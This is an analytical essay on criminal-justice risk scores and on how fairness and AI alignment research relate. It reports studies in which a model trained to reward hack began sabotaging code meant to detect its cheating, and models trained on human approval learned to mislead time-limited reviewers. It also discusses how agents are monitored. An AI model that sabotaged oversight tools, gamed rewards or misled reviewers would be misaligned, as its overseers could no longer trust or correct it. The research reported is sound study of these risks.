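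In language models the two failures can be connected. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for a project to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

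Ordinary training with human feedback made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks that involved taking actions. Hofmann and colleagues had found something similar with dialect, where feedback improved the behaviour it covered and left related behaviour unchanged. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It kept cheating, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The model had apparently been learning something broader than a set of tricks, and the instructions changed what it learned. Because the researchers supplied the documents and chose vulnerable tasks, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

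### A difference of degree?

The debate over COMPAS had no counterpart to the coin example, because the formula only returned a number and took no actions. Critics asked what the score measured and what officials wanted from it, but they had no reason to ask what the formula would pursue in a new situation.

One could argue that this is only a difference of degree. The Illinois parole table also fitted its old cases and failed on new ones. Philadelphia's random forest contained millions of branches that nobody had written. Even a short list of ordinary measurements can contain more information than it appears to. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models could learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

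The reply is mostly right about features. There is no sharp line between nine factors, 8.74 million nodes and billions of weights, and systems become gradually harder for critics to check as they get larger. People were also arguing about hidden proxies for race long before language models existed.

The comparison is much less convincing for goals. When the parole table overestimated one prisoner's risk, that error did not cause the next one. In CoinRun, the system made hundreds of separate moves that all helped it reach the wrong place, including jumps over obstacles in its way. Improving the table's accuracy would have reduced its errors, whereas making the CoinRun system better at running and jumping would only have taken it past the coin more reliably.

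The number of weights doesn't determine which kind of problem a system has. A language model that only gives each defendant a score is in most respects like COMPAS, but harder to interpret. If the same model can also run programs and act on the results, it has many more ways to pursue a wrong goal. But the Anthropic experiment also gives reason to trust the single score less, because what a model learns on one task can change its behaviour on another, and a county that bought such a model probably wouldn't know every task it was trained on.

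## What judges and agencies did with the scores

A risk score has no effect until somebody acts on it. A judge can disregard a score and a legislature can make it binding, yet studies of accuracy and fairness often assume that high scores lead to detention and low scores to release. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the effects of these tools depend on how judges use them.

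### Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Megan Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after the change. In the first months, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those rated low or moderate risk. But judges gradually returned to their old habits, Stevenson told The Intercept (2020), and by the start of 2016 more than half of the gain had disappeared. Outside rural areas, the release rate fell from about 70 percent in January 2010 to 55 percent in January 2016, according to a passage that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote. The rate fell despite the requirement, but a before-and-after comparison can't show why.

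Even the early gain may not have come from the information in the scores. Kentucky's law also required judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they had a reason not to. Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations given to judges changed but the predictions did not, and found that the recommendations affected decisions independently of the predictions. One plausible reason is that a judge who follows an official recommendation has some protection from blame if the defendant later commits a crime.

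Virginia gave judges risk scores to use in sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep the less risky ones out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores. In a 2019 version of the study, they reported longer sentences for defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences for those with lower ones. But they detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

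Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, most notably by being lenient to young defendants, even though youth raises a risk score. Some of what looks like poor use of the tool was therefore disagreement about the purpose of sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young defendants would have received longer sentences relative to others. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a court values each of these results, which can't be determined from the risk score.

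Statewide averages can also hide large differences between judges. In *Judging Risk*, the law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan found that use of the scores in Virginia varied widely, and a survey showed that judges disagreed about whether they should use them at all. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research on judges and risk tools, concludes that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

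### The Dane County trial

The strongest evidence on how a score affects a judge comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomized whether the judge saw the PSA. At a first hearing, the judge could release a defendant on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or impose cash bail. The county recommended one or the other using a formula that combined the three PSA scores with other information.

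*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases. The researchers knew the PSA's recommendation in every case, even when the judge did not. The percentages below come from their counts.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36 percent | 35 percent |
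| Judge imposed cash bail | 25 percent | 26 percent |
| Judge imposed it when the PSA recommended it | 43 percent | 52 percent |
| Judge imposed it when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15 percent | 11 percent |

The judge agreed with the PSA in 76 percent of cases after seeing it, compared with 70 percent without it. The differences in the judge's decisions nearly cancelled out, so the total amount of cash bail hardly changed. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. It found some evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

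To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with missing outcomes, since nobody knows how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation helps because it produces similar groups. For example, if the judge gives signature bonds to 75 of the 100 defendants in each of two similar groups, 60 of the 75 might stay out of trouble in the first group and 63 in the second. Because the groups are alike, about the same number in each would have stayed out of trouble if everyone had received a signature bond. Three more of these people received one in the second group, so about three fewer were given cash bail they did not need. The judge also released three fewer people who got into trouble in the second group, 12 against 15. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total in either.

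Measured this way, seeing the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, whether the outcome was missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the county had followed every recommendation automatically. No defendants had been treated this way, so they could only calculate upper and lower limits, but these were enough to show that automatic decisions would have imposed considerably more unnecessary cash bail, especially on non-white defendants. A language model they tested in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

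Whether the judge or the automatic rule did better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For violent arrests, the judge did better as long as an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrongly granted signature bond. Philadelphia's probation leaders considered missing a serious offender 2.6 times as bad as supervising someone needlessly. Applied here, their weighting would give a ratio of about 0.38, which slightly favours the judge. For missed court dates, the results clearly favoured the judge only if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongly granted signature bond.

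These are interim results from a single county. The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA, and could have applied lessons from the scored cases to the unscored ones, which would make the effect look smaller. The automatic rule may also have been harsh more because of where Dane County set its cut-offs than because of the PSA's nine factors. Even so, the trial is a serious problem for the claim that showing an official a validated score is enough to improve decisions.

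### Software that lawyers and judges did not use

For *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), including Stevenson, gave public defenders software that predicted a client's sentence. Simple Justice's *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016) includes a proposal that appears to describe an early version of the project. Under the proposal, a prediction could help lawyers, particularly inexperienced ones, decide whether to accept a plea bargain, and help them convince doubtful clients that an offer was good. Defence lawyers might therefore seem more likely than judges to welcome a prediction. The plan was to randomise which lawyers received the tool.

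The lawyers had said they were interested in the software, and in tests it predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that Abrams and colleagues could not measure its effect on sentences. In interviews, some lawyers said they did not want to change how they worked and doubted that the software would help. Others distrusted it because it lacked information they had about the case. That worry is reasonable for any single client, but the lawyers had the extra information and still predicted less accurately, which suggests that it was a poor reason to distrust the software overall.

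Pennsylvania's judges behaved similarly. In 2020 the state told its criminal courts to consult a tool that estimates a person's chance of reconviction within three years of release. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an interview study by Dasha Pruss, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. In a summary of the study, Pruss attributes this mostly to how the courts were organised rather than to individual judges' distrust of technology.

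If nobody uses a tool, its biases do little harm, but its supporters cannot claim any benefits for it either. The Pennsylvania and Virginia findings also make the safeguards in *Loomis* look less useful, because telling judges not to rely too heavily on COMPAS addresses only one of the ways they can misuse it.

### Louisiana's binding score

Under a 2024 Louisiana law, most people already in prison can ask for parole only if a computer program called TIGER rates them low risk, so a score can now prevent officials from granting parole. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, though some would not have been eligible for parole anyway. Seven experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to exclude so many prisoners automatically.

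Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 who uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his parole hearing, he learned by letter that his moderate score had made him ineligible. Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar record when he went before the board in 2021. A board member asked him whether the scoring tool might be wrong, his warden praised his efforts, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was working as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole.

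As with Borden and Prater, one pair of cases can't show how often a tool is wrong, but this pair does show that the law took away the chance to contest the score. TIGER relies mostly on facts such as work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole violations. Nothing a prisoner does to reform can lower the score. Sonja Starr, a law professor, also thinks the rule may violate the constitutional ban on retroactively increasing punishment.

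The corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built TIGER with a $1.75 million federal grant so that prisons could direct counselling and job training to the people most likely to reoffend. Used that way, a person with a high score gets help, and an error wastes a place on a course. In 2018 the parole board began considering the scores as one factor among many. In 2024 the Louisiana Legislature required a "low-risk level designation" for parole, from a "validated" instrument approved by the head of corrections. But validating a tool's rankings doesn't show that people rated moderate are too dangerous to release, or even to receive a hearing.

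The bill's sponsor, Senator Patrick McMath, argued that the board was receiving so many hopeless applications that it couldn't give priority to deserving prisoners. Screening is a sensible response to an overloaded board, but the board heard 40 percent fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. Governor Jeff Landry argued more broadly that parole releases unreformed criminals. According to the state's figures, 22.2 percent of people released on parole reoffended within five years, compared with 40.3 percent of those who served their full terms. This gap is weaker evidence for parole than it seems, because a competent board would release the safer prisoners, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the board was choosing badly.

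Parole has become much rarer. According to ProPublica, the board held 714 hearings in Landry's first two years and freed 185 people, compared with 1,785 hearings and 858 people in the two years before. At the earlier approval rate, 714 hearings would have freed about 343 people, so the board also approved a smaller share of the cases it heard. The same law required a unanimous vote and three years without a disciplinary offence, and Landry appointed five of the seven members. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, says an earlier reform had already released many of the easier cases. At least 70 hearings were cancelled because of risk scores in the first four and a half months, but nobody has separated the score's total effect from that of the other causes.

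The state has also made exceptions. ProPublica found that the board did not have to require low scores when it considered releasing prisoners for deportation in August 2025. Abbott's defense was that these prisoners would not be supervised in the community. That is a real difference, but it also means the score was binding only where the state's leaders wanted fewer releases.

### Organisations and voters that rejected the tools

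Some early supporters of risk scores turned against them. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a group that campaigns to reduce jailing before trial, had spent years encouraging courts to adopt them. In its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020), it said it had been wrong. It had expected judges to release more people once they saw data showing how rarely released people get into trouble. Some places did release many more, but others did not, and racial disparities persisted in both. The institute now opposed using the tools even to set release conditions such as curfews and electronic monitoring, because the tools "are derived from data reflecting structural racism".

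A group of researchers replied in an open letter, which became *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They argued that the tools can reduce detention of both white people and people of colour when officials actually use the results. They have a point about bias that the institute did not fully answer, since a judge without a score still sees the same arrest record. But that condition about officials using the results is a large one, and in Dane County, always following the recommendation would have increased cash bail. The institute's practical argument is stronger than its argument about data. It observed that successful reforms had depended on a commitment to jailing fewer people, and a county with that commitment can release people without a score.

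A 2018 California law would have abolished cash bail and had courts use risk assessments to help decide whom to release. Bail companies, which the law would have put out of business, forced a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56 percent of voters rejected the law. Some civil rights groups also opposed it because they distrusted the algorithms. The ballot asked a single question about both changes, so the result can't show which of them voters disliked, though it is sometimes described as a public rejection of risk scores. The vote kept cash bail, which the Pretrial Justice Institute also opposed.

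Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based *solely* on profiling or on personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Most recidivism tools consider a proven offence, so they are more likely to fall into the Act's "high-risk" category, which is regulated but not banned. That category expressly includes law enforcement tools that assess the risk of "offending or re-offending" when they do not rely solely on profiling. The Act's definition of law enforcement covers bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so Catalonia's prison tool, RisCanvi, is probably high-risk if it counts as AI.

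The makers and users of high-risk systems will have to meet standards for data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for this category (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Simple tools may be exempt, because the Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes rules that people alone have written. It is therefore unclear whether the Act covers a points table like the PSA, although such a table can affect a person's freedom as much as a neural network can.

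### Oversight when the system acts

The AI Act's oversight rule requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, override its output and stop it. It also lists *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as a danger. Reviewers can instead fail by ignoring the output, as judges in Kentucky and Pennsylvania mostly did, though ignoring a mediocre score may not be a failure.

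Ignoring a risk score is fairly safe because the judge still has to decide, and does so as if the tool did not exist. But an AI agent that edits files or sends payments will keep acting if its supervisor stops reading the log. The finding that judges often ignore algorithms is therefore reassuring for risk scores but worrying for agents, because a supervisor who ignores an agent has the same effect as one who approves everything it does.

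Reviewers find it harder to stay attentive when they have many actions to check. At 30 seconds per action, a person can check 960 in an eight-hour day, and a group of agents can easily produce more than that in an hour. Developers therefore use a second AI system to flag suspicious actions for people to review. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the second system flags all 10 along with 1 percent of the harmless ones. The reviewer receives about 1,010 alerts, and roughly 99 percent of them are false. The same arithmetic applies to a risk tool that predicts a rare crime. A reviewer who has dismissed several hundred false alerts may well dismiss a real one too.

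Some outputs are also too difficult for the reviewer to judge. A bail judge can read a defendant's record and assess the risk independently, but someone who asks a model for a long program may be unable to tell whether it is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then had people with limited time check the answers. The training made the models more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems.

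COMPAS could not have learned to persuade judges, because nobody adjusted its formula to make them believe it. Wen and colleagues gave their reviewers only a few minutes, and more time or better tools would probably have helped. In *scalable oversight*, AI systems assist the reviewer by pointing out errors or breaking a problem into parts that a person can check. This moves some of the trust to the assistant, so it works only if the assistant is reliable or its own mistakes are easier to spot. Automatic tests and computer-checked proofs are better where available, since fatigue and persuasion don't affect them. But they can confirm only that a result meets a written specification, and much of the dispute over risk scores was about what the specification should have been.

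### Deciding not to deploy

If neither accuracy tests nor human review is good enough, an agency can decline to use a system. The Center for Justice Innovation's *A Line in the Sand* (2025) describes a meeting where participants discussed a temporary halt to AI in criminal justice. They expected it would be hard to persuade people in the field, who are so keen to experiment.

AI companies had a similar argument in 2026 about much more capable systems. In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Supporters of delay say that methods for checking these models are still weak, and that developers should improve them before the models become harder to control. The main argument against delay is that rivals will keep going.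 President Donald Trump told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026). The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser similarly argued, about AI research on codes, that slowing down assumes discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Delay also postpones any benefits from the models.

A county that rejects a risk tool can be sure its own judges won't use it, even if other counties do, but a company that delays a model can't be sure that others won't develop the same capabilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that Anthropic's delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. By that measure the delay achieved very little, though the security work may be worth more than the lost time, and a joint delay by several companies would have a larger effect.

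But the reasons for waiting are also stronger for frontier models. The Pretrial Justice Institute could change its mind after years of promoting risk scores, and a court that agreed could stop using them the next day. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, or undo what an agent has already done. Good evidence also takes time. The Dane County researchers published their first analysis in 2020 and were still working with interim data in 2024, though the tool they studied had nine inputs and did not change during the study. AI companies often replace a model within months, so a similar trial would usually finish after the model it tested was out of use.

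## How ideas passed between fairness and alignment researchers

The main ideas of AI alignment predate the argument over COMPAS. Wiener, Yudkowsky and Bostrom set them out between 1960 and 2014, and ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, its investigation of COMPAS, in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared only a month after *Machine Bias*, too soon for the investigation to have influenced it much. If the COMPAS debate influenced alignment research, it did so later, through particular people, citations and borrowed methods.

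### Two ancestries

Yudkowsky and Bostrom asked what a hypothetical system far more capable than people would do with a badly chosen goal, and concluded that somebody had to solve this problem before anyone built such a system. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit *Concrete Problems* with turning this worry into a technical programme. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritises preventing human extinction.

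*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, dates the adoption of the name "AI safety" to around 2015. In the writer's view, researchers who feared extinction chose the name partly to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems like self-driving cars that crash. Some of them then used "alignment" for the narrower problem of stopping a superintelligent system from going rogue.

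Fairness researchers started from systems already in use. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace their field to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and the social study of science and technology. Its two main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), both date from 2018. Together they accepted 138 main papers in 2020 and 444 in 2025, according to counts by Silva (2026), writing with Serena Oduro in *Whose Safety?*

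COMPAS clearly shaped research on fairness. In 2019 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, published its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. The report attributes much of the previous two years' technical research on fairness to a single dataset, the Broward County COMPAS scores that ProPublica had released. So one way COMPAS could have influenced alignment was through alignment researchers reading the work on fairness.

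### Texts that joined the two subjects

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who worked on alignment, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, wrote that problems of fairness and bias in machine learning "are fundamentally alignment problems". They cited five technical papers on fairness, including one from 2016 by Kleinberg and colleagues, whose theorem about risk scores dates from the same year. This is a documented link from the COMPAS dispute to alignment research, but a limited one, since fairness takes up two sentences of their argument and their example is hiring.

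The argument comes from economics. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete because it has no term for what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Nobody can list every such contingency, and some terms would be useless because no court could check whether the parties had kept them. Law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people who write rewards for AI systems have the same difficulty, so errors in rewards are routine and mostly unavoidable. They propose research on machines that could fill gaps as people do, by drawing on laws and social norms.

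Their comparison fits risk scores well. Developers predict arrests because nobody can observe every crime, much as a buyer can only write contract terms that a court can verify. The comparison fits less well for strategic behavior, because COMPAS had no reward to pursue. They call an AI system "weakly strategic" if its stated reward differs from what people want, since it will then pursue its own reward even at people's expense.

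Ideas also moved from alignment research to fairness research. In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) of the RAND Corporation used the vocabulary of value alignment to discuss fairness. They cited ProPublica alongside technical work on aligning machines, and criticized most research for looking at one program at a time. Their example is a tool that Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues helped build to flag high-risk cases for child welfare staff. It was more accurate than existing practice, but staff overrode it more often than was justified. Osoba and colleagues conclude that alignment should cover the whole chain of decisions, which in criminal justice runs from police patrols to parole. The Pennsylvania judges who ignored the risk scores they were given are evidence for this view.

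Gabriel and Ghazavi, who count biased criminal justice tools as a kind of misalignment, also ask whether AI differs from older technology. They compare it with the low bridges that Robert Moses designed in New York, which, according to Langdon Winner, kept public transport from poorer and mostly non-white districts out of richer areas. They see algorithmic bias as largely a continuation of this problem, in which a design builds in somebody's values. They think the new difficulties begin with systems that have many possible actions and can find solutions that surprise their designers. It also makes sense to ask whether such a system has a lasting disposition, such as compassion, which would be a strange question about a bridge or a points table.

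*The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020) presented fairness and alignment to general readers as one subject. According to Grabb (2024), who reviewed the book for forensic psychiatrists, the first of its three parts covers representation, fairness and transparency, including the history of parole prediction in Illinois. The second covers learning from rewards, and the third covers machines that imitate people, infer what they want, and remain uncertain. Cathy O'Neil, a critic of biased algorithms, endorsed the book, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Putting parole scores first helps readers, because someone who understands why arrests are a poor measure of crime will easily see what can go wrong with a reward. The order is not historical, since alignment researchers did not start with parole scores and build on them.

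### Peter Eckersley and the Partnership on AI

The strongest personal link is Peter Eckersley, who used impossibility theorems from ethics to argue against giving AI a single objective. He had known Julia Angwin, the lead reporter on *Machine Bias*, since 2010, when both were investigating how companies track people online. In 2014 they built a scorecard of secure messaging services together. Partnership on AI (2018) announced him as its first director of research, with a brief that included safety and fairness. After his death in 2022, Angwin wrote in The Markup that he had taken up a problem she had, for once, diagnosed before he did.

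Angwin calls the Partnership's 2019 publication "his report", which gives Eckersley slightly too much credit. He probably did more than anyone to organise the work, but the report and its ten requirements were a group effort. The Partnership's staff wrote it with suggestions or text from 30 to 40 member organisations, and its working group on fairness contributed heavily. The report lists no individual author. In a note on his website, Eckersley says only that "we convened a group" of experts.

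| Requirement | A problem behind it |
|---|---|
| Training data must measure the intended outcome | Arrests are a poor record of crime |
| Developers must measure and reduce bias | Leaving out race does not remove its influence |
| Tools must keep different predictions separate | Missing a court date is not the same as a violent crime |
| Users must be able to interpret predictions easily | People may take the top score out of five to mean a risk above 80 percent |
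| Predictions must come with a measure of confidence | "60 percent" could mean 55 to 65 or 30 to 90 |
| Users must attend training | Clerks enter facts wrongly and judges misread scores |
| Policymakers must set the policy goals | The cut-off determines how many people go to jail |
| Designs and data must be open to outside research | Companies claim trade secrecy |
| Records must let defendants challenge a score | Staff can manipulate the questionnaire |
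| Jurisdictions must keep checking tools in use | Policing and courts differ from place to place |

The experts agreed almost unanimously that no existing tool was ready to help decide whether to detain someone without an individual hearing. They disagreed about whether any tool ever could be. They also favoured requiring a risk tool to be better than other possible reforms, not just better than current practice. That is a good standard, but studies that compare COMPAS only with judges or volunteers don't apply it.

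The report illustrates unequal false positive rates with the 77 percent figure from ProPublica's regression on violence scores. That figure is not a false positive rate, and Rudin and colleagues had already challenged the regression.

It is hard to tell what Eckersley carried from this work into alignment. According to *About Peter Eckersley*, he worked on policy for recidivism prediction and also on SafeLife, an environment for testing the safety of systems that learn from rewards. He later studied whether language models are overconfident, a question about calibration, which Northpointe's defenders had relied on. But calibration is a standard idea in statistics, and he could have learned it elsewhere. He also knew that the two kinds of system differed. Fortune's *Law Enforcement Shouldn’t Rely Entirely on A.I* (2019) reports his observation that much of the courts' software used older techniques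 rather than the latest machine learning. His career is good evidence that the fields were in contact, but weaker evidence that any particular idea passed between them.

### Measuring things that nobody can observe

The strongest case for influence is measurement theory, which social scientists use to measure things they can't observe directly. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied it to algorithmic fairness in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), with "risk of recidivism" as one example. They argued that a risk score rests on assumptions about how an unobservable quantity relates to things like arrests, and that people should state and test those assumptions.

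Three years later both co-wrote *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), a paper on language models and similar systems. Chouldechova, who had proved one of the fairness theorems, was another co-author. The paper adapts a scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. A later version, *Position* (2025), separates four levels. The examples in this table are invented.

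| Level | Risk score | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept, with all its meanings | Dangerousness | Deception |
| Systematised concept, with a definition | Committing a violent crime within two years | Reporting work that the agent did not do |
| Measurement instrument | A search of arrest records by name and date of birth | A second model that compares the agent's report with a log of its actions |
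| Measurements | Yes or no for each defendant | The share of 500 tasks flagged |

Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. They choose a test for "deception" without saying what they mean by it. Writing down the second level lets people who can't build a test argue about what it should measure. It also helps locate failures. If the second model misses false reports, the test is at fault. If it catches them all but the agent misleads people with carefully chosen truths, the definition is too narrow.

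Here the same people applied the same method from fairness research to the evaluation of AI models, so the similarity is a result of influence. It is less clear that alignment researchers learned the lesson from them. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) closely examined 163 papers that address both fields' concerns or the tension between them. About three quarters of those from each field discuss what evaluations can establish. On the safety side, for example, Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true might instead be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation. Researchers could easily discover that problem without having heard of COMPAS.

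Flores and colleagues had already drawn on this tradition of measurement in 2016, when they used psychologists' standards to criticize ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. But they accepted arrests as a measure of reoffending, whereas Jacobs and Wallach used measurement theory to question that measure.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the two groups are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to discard papers that were not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 contained only ethics terms, and 609 contained both.

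They then linked every two people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Of these links, 83.1 percent joined people in the same camp. The figure would have been about 51 percent if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, so the preference for co-authors from the same camp is strong.

The overall figure of 83.1 percent for ties within safety or within ethics describes less of the field than it seems to, because 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in the network had used terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' ties were with other safety researchers, and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' ties were with other ethics researchers. For every 100 ties between the two groups, these rates imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, which puts 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1 percent,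 within a group. Since these two groups alone produce the overall figure, Roytburg and Miller apparently either left out the authors who used both sets of terms or assigned each of them to a side.

Roytburg and Miller's second main conclusion is that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and 88.1 percent of these passed through the 5 percent of authors with the most connections. In the abstract, they credit 5 percent of *papers* with more than 85 percent of the connections, but the results are for *authors*. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from some researchers having very many co-authors, which would be true whatever the two groups were.

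Distances in the co-authorship network also suggest a milder separation. Co-authorship connected 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers within five steps, compared with 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers and 16.9 percent of mixed pairs. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be connected that closely to a given safety researcher than to a given ethics researcher.

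Sorting by terms is crude. "Validation" and "explainability" are on the safety list, so a fairness paper that uses either word could count as mixed. "AI in criminal justice" is on the ethics list, so work on risk scores is more likely to count as ethics, whatever its method. More importantly, co-authorship doesn't show who reads whom. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield drew on fairness research without a co-author from that field. The study also leaves out books, reports and preprints, which include most of the texts that connected the two subjects.

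Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to measuring influence, because they examined how papers in each field refer to the other. In their collection of 3,555 papers, about 40 percent of safety papers referred to ethics research, and 25 percent of ethics papers referred to safety research. Most of these references were in passing. A language model scored each paper on how much it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, and classed 95.4 percent as "disengagement". That label does not fit many of these papers, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, and leaving superintelligence out of a paper on biased X-ray models is not a refusal.

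Only 59 papers seriously combined the two fields' problems, and 32 attacked the other field's whole approach. The overlap was mostly about values, such as whose preferences a reward model should represent, and hardly ever about engineering. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust against attack, a subject of about 20 percent of the "disengaged" papers.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

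In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some fairness researchers objected that the letter favoured speculative risks over harm that AI companies were already causing. They argue that money, talent and political attention are limited, and that the people who set priorities in alignment are mostly well-off and unlikely to suffer from a biased score.

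Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, as saying that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". That is true, and it means extinction would be worse, but how much effort to put into preventing it also depends on how likely it is and how much good the effort would do. The fairness researchers' argument also has a gap, because it relies on the assumption that work on one problem takes resources from the other.

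The data Silva and Oduro collected show little of this in research. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at about 5 to 7 percent. But at machine learning and language processing conferences, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025.

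They have a better case about companies. Developers of the most capable models publish frameworks listing the dangers that would make them add safeguards or stop. Most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but don't count discrimination as such a danger. A company could therefore follow its framework fully and still sell a model that treats Black job applicants or defendants worse.

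Silva and Oduro also found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because their definitions put most work on social bias under ethics. In a separate check that doesn't depend on those definitions, only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety, although some of the others were about harm from safety measures, such as filters for toxic language that penalise speakers of African American English. But only 28 of the safety papers were about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Whatever its leaders say in public, the field spends most of its time on interpretability, attacking models to find their weaknesses, and training them to behave.

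Alignment researchers complain in turn that their critics dismiss the danger without arguing against it, for instance by calling language models "spicy autocorrect". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a more serious objection from 2022, that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. That was reasonable for many products at the time, but it is much weaker now that Anthropic's researchers have watched a model try to sabotage code intended to detect its cheating. Their experiment doesn't show that extinction is likely, but critics can no longer base their case on AI being too incompetent to misbehave.

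A second complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument", is that fairness researchers ask for things like justice, which engineers can't build into a model. This fits Chouldechova's formula and Kleinberg's theorem poorly, since they are as exact as anything in alignment. But both are about scoring people, so they have little to offer someone supervising an agent that writes software.

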